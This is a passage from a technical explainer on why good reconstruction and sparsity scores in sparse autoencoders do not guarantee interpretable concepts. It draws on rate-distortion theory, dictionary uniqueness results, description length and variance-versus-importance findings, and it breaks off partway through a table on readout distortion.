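# Why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful concepts in model decompositions

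## What is a model decomposition, and why is it judged by reconstruction and sparsity?

A model decomposition rewrites the numbers inside a neural network as a combination of simpler parts. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Researchers hope that each part will stand for a concept, meaning a variable that a person can name, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The best-known decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes the larger network's internal numbers as a few active units and rebuilds them from those units. Researchers usually grade an SAE on how accurately it rebuilds the numbers and how few units it uses, neither of which measures whether any unit stands for a concept.

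### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind present-day chatbots, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one chosen place in the model for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of a single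 MLP.

Individual neurons, the obvious parts of a layer to inspect, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to such a mixture is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

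The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Moving an activation along that direction should strengthen the concept's influence on the model's behaviour, and the activation's projection onto the direction should show how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions because every concept is represented this way, while the weak version claims this only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple linear predictors recover many concepts from activations. They also list substantial evidence against the strong version, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

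A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network had to compress five synthetic concepts into two dimensions and then recover all five. Each concept was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When every concept was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The overlap makes one active concept look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare concepts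 are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint activity.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in full-sized language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because training can favour them even when nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

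### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that each activation really is a sum of a few concept directions out of a long, unknown list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set the task in these terms: learn a dictionary of vectors such that every direction on the unknown list has a close match in the dictionary. An SAE attempts this with one encoding step and one decoding step. For an activation $x$,

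$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry $f_i$ of the resulting code is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its dictionary vector $d_i$ and adds up the products to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The code usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

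Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a latent, which is a number that the encoder computes, from a concept, which is a characteristic that someone describes in words. They call a latent "interpretable" only if its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Whether a given latent meets this condition has to be tested.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

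$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the squared error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. The formula contains no term for concepts, and none for what the model goes on to do with the activation.

The natural penalty is the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the latents' values, the L1 penalty. This has a side effect called shrinkage. Take a latent whose dictionary vector has length 1 and whose correct value is 3. Training minimises $(3-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum lies at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$, which is too low for every positive $\lambda$. Early SAEs used a function called ReLU for $\sigma$, and much of the later work went into replacements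 that avoid the problem. ReLU and three of its successors work as follows:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones through, and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, the method of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so that the average is $k$ but a complex input can have more.
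- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent. Its penalty is the count of active latents itself, and training gets round the missing slope by estimating how the average loss changes as a threshold moves.

Several other methods are related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared code. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler components.

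### L0 and explained variance

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and an SAE that does no better than always answering with the mean gives 0.

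A toy SAE with two dimensions and three latents illustrates both. Its dictionary vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), its encoder uses the same vectors, and it has no biases. With TopK and $k = 1$, it gives the following results for three activations.

| Activation | Values before TopK | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, −2.6 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |
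| (0, 3) | 0, 3, −2.4 | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −3, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |

The mean activation is (0, 0), and the squared distances from it are 10, 9 and 25, which add up to 44. Explained variance is 1 − 1/44, about 0.98, at an L0 of 1. With ReLU in place of TopK, two latents would be active for the activation (3, 1), and its reconstruction would be exact. Explained variance would rise to 1, and L0 would rise to 4/3.

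Real SAEs face the same trade-off on a larger scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a fixed method and dictionary size, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot error against L0. A new method counts as an improvement if it has less error at the same L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the usual range of L0 as about 20 to 200, with dictionaries of thousands of latents or more.

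### Why these two numbers became the standard score

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't score a dictionary by comparing it with one. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason the field trains dictionaries for sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, which need no labels.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide their work but reported finding nothing satisfactory. They first tried an information measure, on the idea that the best decomposition minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. This measure did not generally track how readable the latents looked. Runs with hundreds of active latents per input and low error could score better than much sparser runs with higher error. They ended up relying on a mix of reading latents by hand, checking how often each one fired, measuring reconstruction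 error, and testing on toy models with known answers.

Error and L0 are the cheap measures in that mixture because a script can compute both from stored activations, without a human reader or a second model. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large language model to simulate 100,000 latents on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

The early SAEs also produced latents that people could read. One latent found by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar. Another latent responds to DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues say they chose these examples because simple rules can recognise the text, so they also ran a broader check. One of them rated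 latents and neurons over their full range of activity, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

This is fair evidence that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but it is little help in judging whether an SAE with better reconstruction and sparsity scores has better latents than an SAE with worse ones. That is the comparison that matters when researchers use these scores to choose between methods. Rajamanoharan and colleagues partly tested it. They found that JumpReLU gave consistently more accurate reconstructions than an earlier design at the same sparsity, but randomly chosen latents from the two were about equally interpretable. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports only reconstruction and sparsity,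 and infers from the method's resemblance to TopK that its latents should be comparably interpretable. The practice continues in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models by reconstruction at fixed sparsity levels and by the effect on the model's own loss, then presents a single case study of refusals.

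Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without learning useful concepts. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign each one to a tiny region of activation space. A single active latent would then reconstruct any activation almost perfectly. L0 would be 1 and explained variance would approach 1, but the dictionary would be a lookup table with no structure that anyone could learn from.

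### Scoring readability with a language model

Nobody can interpret 16 million latents by hand, so researchers also use a language model. In automated interpretability scoring, they give the model texts on which a latent is active, and it writes a short description of what the texts share. They then give it the description and new texts, without the latent's values, and it predicts where the latent will be active. Cunningham and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and actual values as the score. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the model picks out the texts that activate the latent and its accuracy is the score.

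By this measure, Cunningham and colleagues found SAE latents far more interpretable than random directions or standard statistical decompositions in the early layers of a small model. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

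A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well under an early version of the method because it covers every case where the unit fires, even though it also covers many where it does not. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

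### Three meanings of a useful concept

A readable latent may still not be useful. Bricken and colleagues want a decomposition that is already sparse and accurate to meet further conditions. It should be possible to describe when each latent is active, and that description should hold on varied text. The latent's effects on later layers should fit the description, and the latents together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. Claims that a decomposition has found "useful concepts" combine several such requirements, three of which need separate tests.

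A latent may match a real variable, meaning it is active when the variable is present and inactive otherwise. Experimenters can check this directly in a synthetic test because they generated the data. In a language model, they need a labelled stand-in for the variable, and the labels can be wrong. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between their DNA latent and a rule that recognises strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they sampled, the latent was active on a DNA sequence that the rule missed, for instance because of a space between the letters.

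Testing whether a latent has the causal role its name suggests takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the latent while the model runs. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Such tests are needed because an SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could perfectly match a real pattern in the text that the later layers never use and that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

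Finally, a latent may help someone predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues define the gain as the probability that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it. A latent with an accurate name and a real causal effect may still provide no gain, because the effect may be too small to matter or the person might have predicted the behaviour without the explanation. Conversely, a latent that fired on both Arabic and Hebrew would match neither script, but someone who knew about it might predict quite well when the model was about to write from right to left.

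## What does rate-distortion theory guarantee about a short, accurate code?

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which gives up some accuracy to use fewer bits. Claude Shannon published its central results in 1959. The theory gives the smallest number of bits that any code needs for a chosen accuracy. An SAE can be treated as a lossy compressor of activations, but the theory puts no condition on what the symbols in a code mean. A code can therefore be as short as possible for its accuracy even if it contains no recognisable concepts.

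### The fewest bits for a given error

Let $X$ be the original data and $\hat X$ the version that the receiver rebuilds. Their mutual information is the amount, in bits, that knowing one reveals about the other:

$$I(X;\hat X)=\sum_{x,\hat x}p(x,\hat x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,\hat x)}{p(x)\,p(\hat x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are independent. When $\hat X$ always equals $X$, it is the entropy of $X$, which is the average number of bits it takes to send the data exactly. Shannon's rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information compatible with an average error of at most $D$:

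$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb E[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X).$$

Here $d$ is the distortion measure, such as squared error, and the minimum is over every rule for turning originals into reconstructions. $R(D)$ depends only on the data distribution and the choice of $d$, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) points out.

*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) uses a yes-or-no signal as its worked example. Suppose the answer is "yes" 10% of the time and distortion is the share of wrong answers. Then $R(D) = H(0.1) - H(D)$ for error rates below 10%, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. Sending every answer correctly takes 0.47 bits per answer, and allowing 5% errors reduces this to 0.18. At 10% errors the rate is zero, because the receiver can always answer "no".

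A code with an average error of $D$ or less needs at least $R(D)$ bits per sample. Codes that compress long blocks of samples together can come arbitrarily close to that limit, while a code that handles one sample at a time, as an SAE does, generally needs more bits. Vector quantisation is one way to approach the limit. The sender and receiver share a numbered list of reconstructions, and the sender transmits the number of an entry close to the data. The entries can be numbered in any order, so a code that is optimal by Shannon's standard can be a lookup table like the one Gao and colleagues warned about.

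### Relabelling the code, and not coding at all

Suppose a code sends two bits about each text, one for whether it is in French and one for whether it is a question. Suppose also that these properties are independent and each holds half the time. If the first bit is replaced with one that is 1 when exactly one of the properties holds, the code still uses two bits, and the receiver can work out the original pair from them, so the reconstruction is the same. But the first bit now means "in French or a question, but not both", which is not a concept anyone would look for.

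The same trick works for any code $z$ and any invertible function $g$. The sender transmits $g(z)$, and the receiver applies $g^{-1}$ before decoding. The reconstructions stay the same, so the distortion does too. The mutual information between the data and the code also stays the same, a basic property that *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls reparameterization independence. Any score computed only from distortion and mutual information is therefore the same for the readable code and the scrambled one.

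Alemi and colleagues also consider the identity map, in which the code is a copy of the data. It keeps all the information and has zero distortion, but it does nothing meaningful with the data. For a language model, the identity map amounts to listing the raw neurons, which are often polysemantic. This code is perfectly accurate, though its high rate would count against it.

Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, explain that rate and distortion measure how much information a code stores, but not what it stores or in what form. They imagine one image model whose code holds the positions of objects and another whose code holds their classes. The second has a lower rate and blurrier reconstructions, but it is more useful for classifying the images, while the first is more useful for locating the objects. Form also matters, because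 a linear readout cannot recover "in French" from the scrambled pair of bits above, even though the pair contains all the information.

### What sparsity adds

SAE training favours codes with few active latents, but most relabellings increase the number of active latents. Suppose a code has one active latent, with the value 3. Rotating the code by 45 degrees in the plane of that latent and an inactive one gives both latents the value 2.12. Rotating the decoder to match restores the reconstruction, but L0 has doubled. Reordering the latents leaves L0 unchanged, as does rescaling a latent and adjusting its dictionary vector to compensate, because neither changes which inputs activate a latent.

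Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved conditions under which a close sparse fit recovers the dictionary that generated the data. Suppose each data point is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from a true dictionary of $m$ vectors, plus a little noise. Under the theorem's conditions, any dictionary of the same size that fits the data closely with at most $k$ active vectors per point must match the true one, up to order, scale and an error proportional to the noise. The simplest version requires that two different sparse codes never produce the same data point, and that the data include enough different combinations of dictionary vectors. The learned dictionary also needs a size limit, because otherwise it could store each data point as its own vector.

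This is a real guarantee, and much stronger than anything $R(D)$ provides, but its conditions are demanding. Garfinkle and Hillar show that

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

suitably varied data points are enough. With six vectors used two at a time, that is 96. With 16,384 vectors used 32 at a time, it is more than $10^{105}$. The formula gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one, but no dataset will come anywhere near it.

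The guarantee also fails once the permitted error is too large. Garfinkle and Hillar give the example of perpendicular dictionary vectors of length 1 that never occur together. If the permitted error reaches about 0.71, one vector halfway between two of them can replace both, leaving a single latent for two unrelated things. For TopK SAEs, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that the latents are unique up to order and scale if the reconstruction is exact. The result does not cover SAEs trained on language models, because they leave some reconstruction error.

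Even if the dictionary is unique, its vectors may not be concepts a person could name. The theorem guarantees only that they are the vectors that generated the data. Applying it to a language model also requires assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is close to the disputed strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

### L0 is not a number of bits

Researchers who treat an SAE as a compressor usually take squared error as the distortion and L0 as the rate, and assume that the receiver already has the decoder. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) sets out this mapping. L0 is only a rough match for rate, because it counts the active latents but leaves out most of the bits needed to send them.

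There are about $2^{330}$ ways to choose 32 active latents out of 16,384. If every choice is equally likely, it takes about 330 bits to identify the active latents. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents it takes about 426, although L0 is still 32. Encoding the strengths of the active latents takes more bits. Bell notes in the lecture slides *Rate-Distortion Theory* that a real number takes infinitely many bits to represent perfectly, so the sender has to round. Rounding each strength to 7 bits adds another 224 bits. If some latents are active much more often than others, or tend to be active together, a good code can use fewer bits.

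A plot of error against L0 is not a rate-distortion curve, because two SAEs at the same point on the plot can need quite different numbers of bits, especially if their dictionaries differ in size.

### Counting description length instead

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs by the number of bits instead. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description that is accurate enough. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, their method picks the one whose codes take the fewest bits to send. For a dictionary of $M$ latents and $B$ bits per strength, they use the rough upper bound

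$$\text{bits per input} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

A lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary, so each active latent takes more bits to identify, and the best L0 therefore lies between the extremes.

Description length and L0 can disagree about which latents are best. Suppose concepts A and B are each present half the time. One SAE has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", a case of what researchers call feature splitting. The two SAEs reconstruct equally well. The formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues give these costs, with strengths left out:

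| How often A and B occur together | Latents | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | A; B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% (independent) | A only; B only; both | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| 45% | A; B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 45% | A only; B only; both | 0.55 | 1.57 |

L0 favours splitting in both cases. Description length favours it only when the two concepts nearly always occur together, which seems closer to what a person would want.

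The table's figures differ because Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits for each latent separately. The relabelling argument still holds if the whole code is compressed jointly. Each code can be computed from the other, so both would then need 2 bits in the independent case and about 1.47 in the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify counting separately with a condition they call independent additivity, under which a person can understand each latent alone and the explanation of several active latents is the sum of their separate explanations. The preference for readable latents therefore comes from an assumption about human readers, not from compression theory.

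Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A publicly available SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activation values at 7 bits each needs 5,376. At the opposite extreme, they give a figure of 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text. However, they get that figure by multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 M$, and the formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but its advantage over the dictionary is much smaller. The comparison also favors the SAE, as they acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance while the other two are treated as lossless.

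"Interpretability as Compression" tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. It compared the description lengths of SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels, all trained to the same error, after rounding each active strength to about 5 bits. The narrow SAEs with high L0 (many active features per image) learned small fragments of digits. The wide, very sparse ones learned something close to whole digits, as if they had memorised examples. The SAE with the shortest description learned longer strokes that could be part of several digits.

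This is encouraging but limited, since it rests on inspecting samples of latents from one simple dataset, and the information measure that Bricken and colleagues tried on a language model was a poor guide to readability. The method also assumes that the decoder takes negligibly few bits to send. At 8 bits per number, the decoder of the GPT-2 SAE would take about 154 million bits, which is only 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a lookup table needs a new dictionary vector for each new input, so the number of decoder bits per token never shrinks. Leaving those bits out therefore favours lookup tables, which the method should reject.

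*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a fuller count for image models, adding up the bits needed to encode which units are active, their values, the remaining error and the dictionary. Its units are blocks, which are groups of latents that become active together. Blocks of about three dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which counting active units alone would not have shown.

### Superposition as lossy compression

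The network under study can also be seen as a compressor. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe two rate-distortion problems, one nested inside the other. In the outer problem, the network passes information about its input $X$ through a layer with activations $H$:

$$R_{\text{network}}(D)=\min_{p(h\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb E[d(Y,f(H))]\,\le\, D} I(X;H),$$

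where $Y$ is the correct output and $f(H)$ is what the rest of the network computes from the layer. The distortion is error on the network's task. If the task requires more concepts than the layer has neurons, superposition lets the network keep them at the cost of some interference. In the inner problem, the SAE compresses the activations:

$$R_{\text{SAE}}(D)=\min_{p(z\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb E\lVert H-\hat H\rVert^2\,\le\, D} \mathbb E\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

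The "rate" in this second formula is the L1 penalty of early SAEs, not a number of bits. In many SAE designs, halving every latent and doubling its dictionary vector would halve this rate without changing the reconstruction or the information in the code, so the designer has to fix the lengths of the vectors. The distortion is a bigger mismatch, because the SAE has to reproduce whatever is large in an activation, while only some parts of the activation affect the network's output. Bereska and colleagues list this as one way their approach can fail, since an SAE may preserve irrelevant details and miss what the computation depends on.

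They use the framework to measure how much superposition a layer contains. They take each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many inputs and compute

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i},$$

which is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. Four equally active latents give $F = 4$, so a layer of two neurons would hold two "effective features" per neuron. If one latent had 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, $F$ would be about 2.6. The measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer in toy networks.

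That result supports $F$ as a count, but $F$ depends only on the latents' shares of activity, so it cannot show that they are concepts. The count also assumes one latent per genuine feature. $F$ is too high if the SAE splits a feature into several latents and too low if the SAE merges features.

### Adding a third quantity

Alemi and colleagues found the same gap in variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code. Maximising the ELBO, the usual training objective, amounts to minimising the sum of a distortion and a rate. If the encoder and decoder are flexible enough, the lowest possible sum equals the entropy of the data, however it is split between distortion and rate. A model whose code carries all the information can therefore score the same as one whose code carries none and whose decoder has learned to generate realistic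 data without it.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data generated from a hidden two-valued variable plus noise. The data carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An autoencoder trained on the usual objective reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its code had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and its code formed two clusters that matched the hidden variable. They saw the same pattern from dozens of random starting points. An SAE is unlikely to fail in quite this way, because its decoder only adds up vectors and cannot generate varied activations from an empty code. The remedy is also hard to copy, because they set the 0.5-nat target using their knowledge of how the data were made.

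In image compression, the missing quantity was how natural the result looks. Codes that minimise squared error at low bit rates often produce blurry images. Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality by how far the distribution of reconstructed images is from the distribution of real ones, and add a limit on that distance to Shannon's function:

$$R(D,P)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)} I(X;\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[d(X,\hat X)]\le D,\;\; \delta(p_X,p_{\hat X})\le P .$$

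Here $\delta$ is the distance between the two distributions. They proved that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect perceptual quality raises the rate-distortion curve, so reaching some error levels takes more bits.

The yes-or-no signal from earlier shows why. With no bits, a receiver who always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time, but the answers don't match the signal's distribution because they never include a "yes". To match it, the receiver has to answer "yes" at random 10% of the time, which raises the error to 18%. For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect perceptual quality at a given rate never requires more than twice the minimum error. It was unclear at first whether practical codes could reach the limits in Blau and Michaeli's formula, but *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes later theorems showing that they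 can when they work on long blocks.

This shows that a code with a good position on the rate-distortion curve can still have a defect, and that fixing the defect can make the position worse. It does not prove the same about concepts in SAEs. Perceptual quality depends only on the reconstructions, so relabelling the code does not change it, just as it does not change rate or distortion. A third quantity for SAEs has to compare the latents themselves with something outside the code. Mencattini and colleagues do this by measuring polysemanticity against known concept directions, which are available only in synthetic data.

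## Which information does squared error discard first?

When an SAE cannot reproduce an activation exactly, a squared-error loss determines which part it discards. For Gaussian data, the optimal code drops the components with the least variance first, whatever the model uses them for.

### Reverse water-filling

For a single Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$, Cover and Thomas (1991), in the textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, derive the rate-distortion function

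$$R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\quad\text{for } D\le\sigma^2,$$

and $R(D)=0$ for larger $D$. Each extra bit divides the smallest possible error by four.

Now suppose that the data have several independent components with variances $\sigma_i^2$, and that the total error may be at most $D$. The sender has to decide how much error $D_i$ to accept in each component. Reducing $D_i$ slightly costs bits in proportion to $1/D_i$, so precision is most expensive where the error is already small. If two components had different errors, the sender could save bits by letting the smaller error grow and shrinking the larger one. The best code therefore has the same error $\theta$ in every component, with one exception. If a component's variance is below $\theta$, the receiver can achieve an error equal to that variance by always answering with the mean, so the sender spends nothing on it:

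$$D_i=\min(\theta,\sigma_i^2),\qquad \sum_i D_i=D.$$

This rule is called reverse water-filling because $\theta$ acts like a water level, and the code describes only components with variance above it. For correlated Gaussian data, the same rule applies to the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by variance.

For example, if two independent components have variances 4 and 0.25 and the allowed total squared error is 0.5, the water level is 0.25. The first component then gets $\tfrac12\log_2(4/0.25)=2$ bits and the second gets none. The table compares this code with two other ways to allocate 2 bits. Its last column shows how often the reconstruction has the right sign for the second component.

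| Bits for first component | Bits for second component | Total squared error | Explained variance | Correct sign for second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 75% | 83% |
| 0 | 2 | 4.02 | 5.5% | 92% |

If the model's decision depends only on the second component, the code with the best score contains no information about that component and predicts its sign no better than chance. The code that keeps the second component explains about 5.5% of the variance, so it would look like a failure. A sender who knew that only the sign mattered could transmit it exactly with one bit. Indirect rate-distortion theory covers this kind of problem.

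The SAE loss has a bias similar to that of an optimal Gaussian code, although SAEs limit the number of active latents rather than bits, and the concepts they are meant to find are absent most of the time. If a concept is present on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else, leaving it out of the dictionary adds $pa^2$ to the average squared error. Omitting a concept with strength 1 on 5% of tokens adds 0.05, while omitting one with strength 3 on 0.1% of tokens adds only 0.009.

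### Do networks use their low-variance directions?

The two-component example matters because networks do not always give the most variance to the information they use most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two independent features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new data. Although the network read both features out in the same way from the layer just before the output, the easy one accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%.

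Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning explains part of it. Features that were more common in the training data also took up more variance. An earlier paper on these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that autoencoders trained on squared error may therefore neglect features that matter to a model's computations. This prediction about SAEs is inferred from the form of the loss, and the results from the small network make it plausible.

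GPT-2 is a more extreme case. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of its smallest version. Removing the variation along both directions, while keeping their mean, did not worsen the model's predictions on a test passage. Quemy also pushed activations a fixed distance along various directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

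Other models differ. In the final layer of Pythia-70m, a small open research model, reaching 90% of the variance takes 309 of the 512 directions, and the high-variance directions are roughly the ones that matter to the output. Variance is also spread widely in the final layers of the Qwen models that Quemy tested, but in the middle layers of those models almost all of it lies in one direction.

Even in GPT-2, choosing directions by variance causes only part of the increase in prediction error. Keeping the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269. Keeping 32 directions chosen for their effect on the output scores still raised it to 236. All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity, so any method that keeps only a few will raise perplexity a lot.

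*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This fits the two-component example, where the first component has a large variance but no effect on the decision. It fits the paper's own measurements less well. They show 90% of the variance after GPT-2's third block in 2 of 768 dimensions, and roughly equal sensitivity in all 768. If both measurements were right, importance would be as concentrated as variance. Variance and importance can diverge only if sensitivity is unequal, as Quemy measured in the final layer.

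### Which readouts survive compression?

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies the same problem through readouts, the simple predictors that recover a target variable from activations. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the activation for one of $n$ tokens, and let $y$ list the target's value for each token, such as 1 for French and 0 for anything else. Ridge regression fits a linear readout by minimising its mean squared error plus a penalty $\mu$ times the squared length of its weight vector. The fitted readout's predictions are

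$$\hat y=K_X\,y,\qquad K_X=X\,(X^\top X+n\mu I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The ridge prediction operator $K_X$ depends on the activations $X$ and the penalty but not on the target, so multiplying any target $y$ by $K_X$ gives the predictions of the best ridge readout for that target. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions $\hat X$, and defines the readout distortion for $y$ as the squared distance between their predictions, $\lVert K_X y-K_{\hat X}y\rVert^2$.

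Deshpande proves that squared error and L0 do not determine this distortion. The proof uses two tokens and two codes, and with $\mu=0.5$ it gives these numbers:

| | Original | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| L0 | | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Readout for "is token 1", on token 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
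| Readout for "is token 2", on token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

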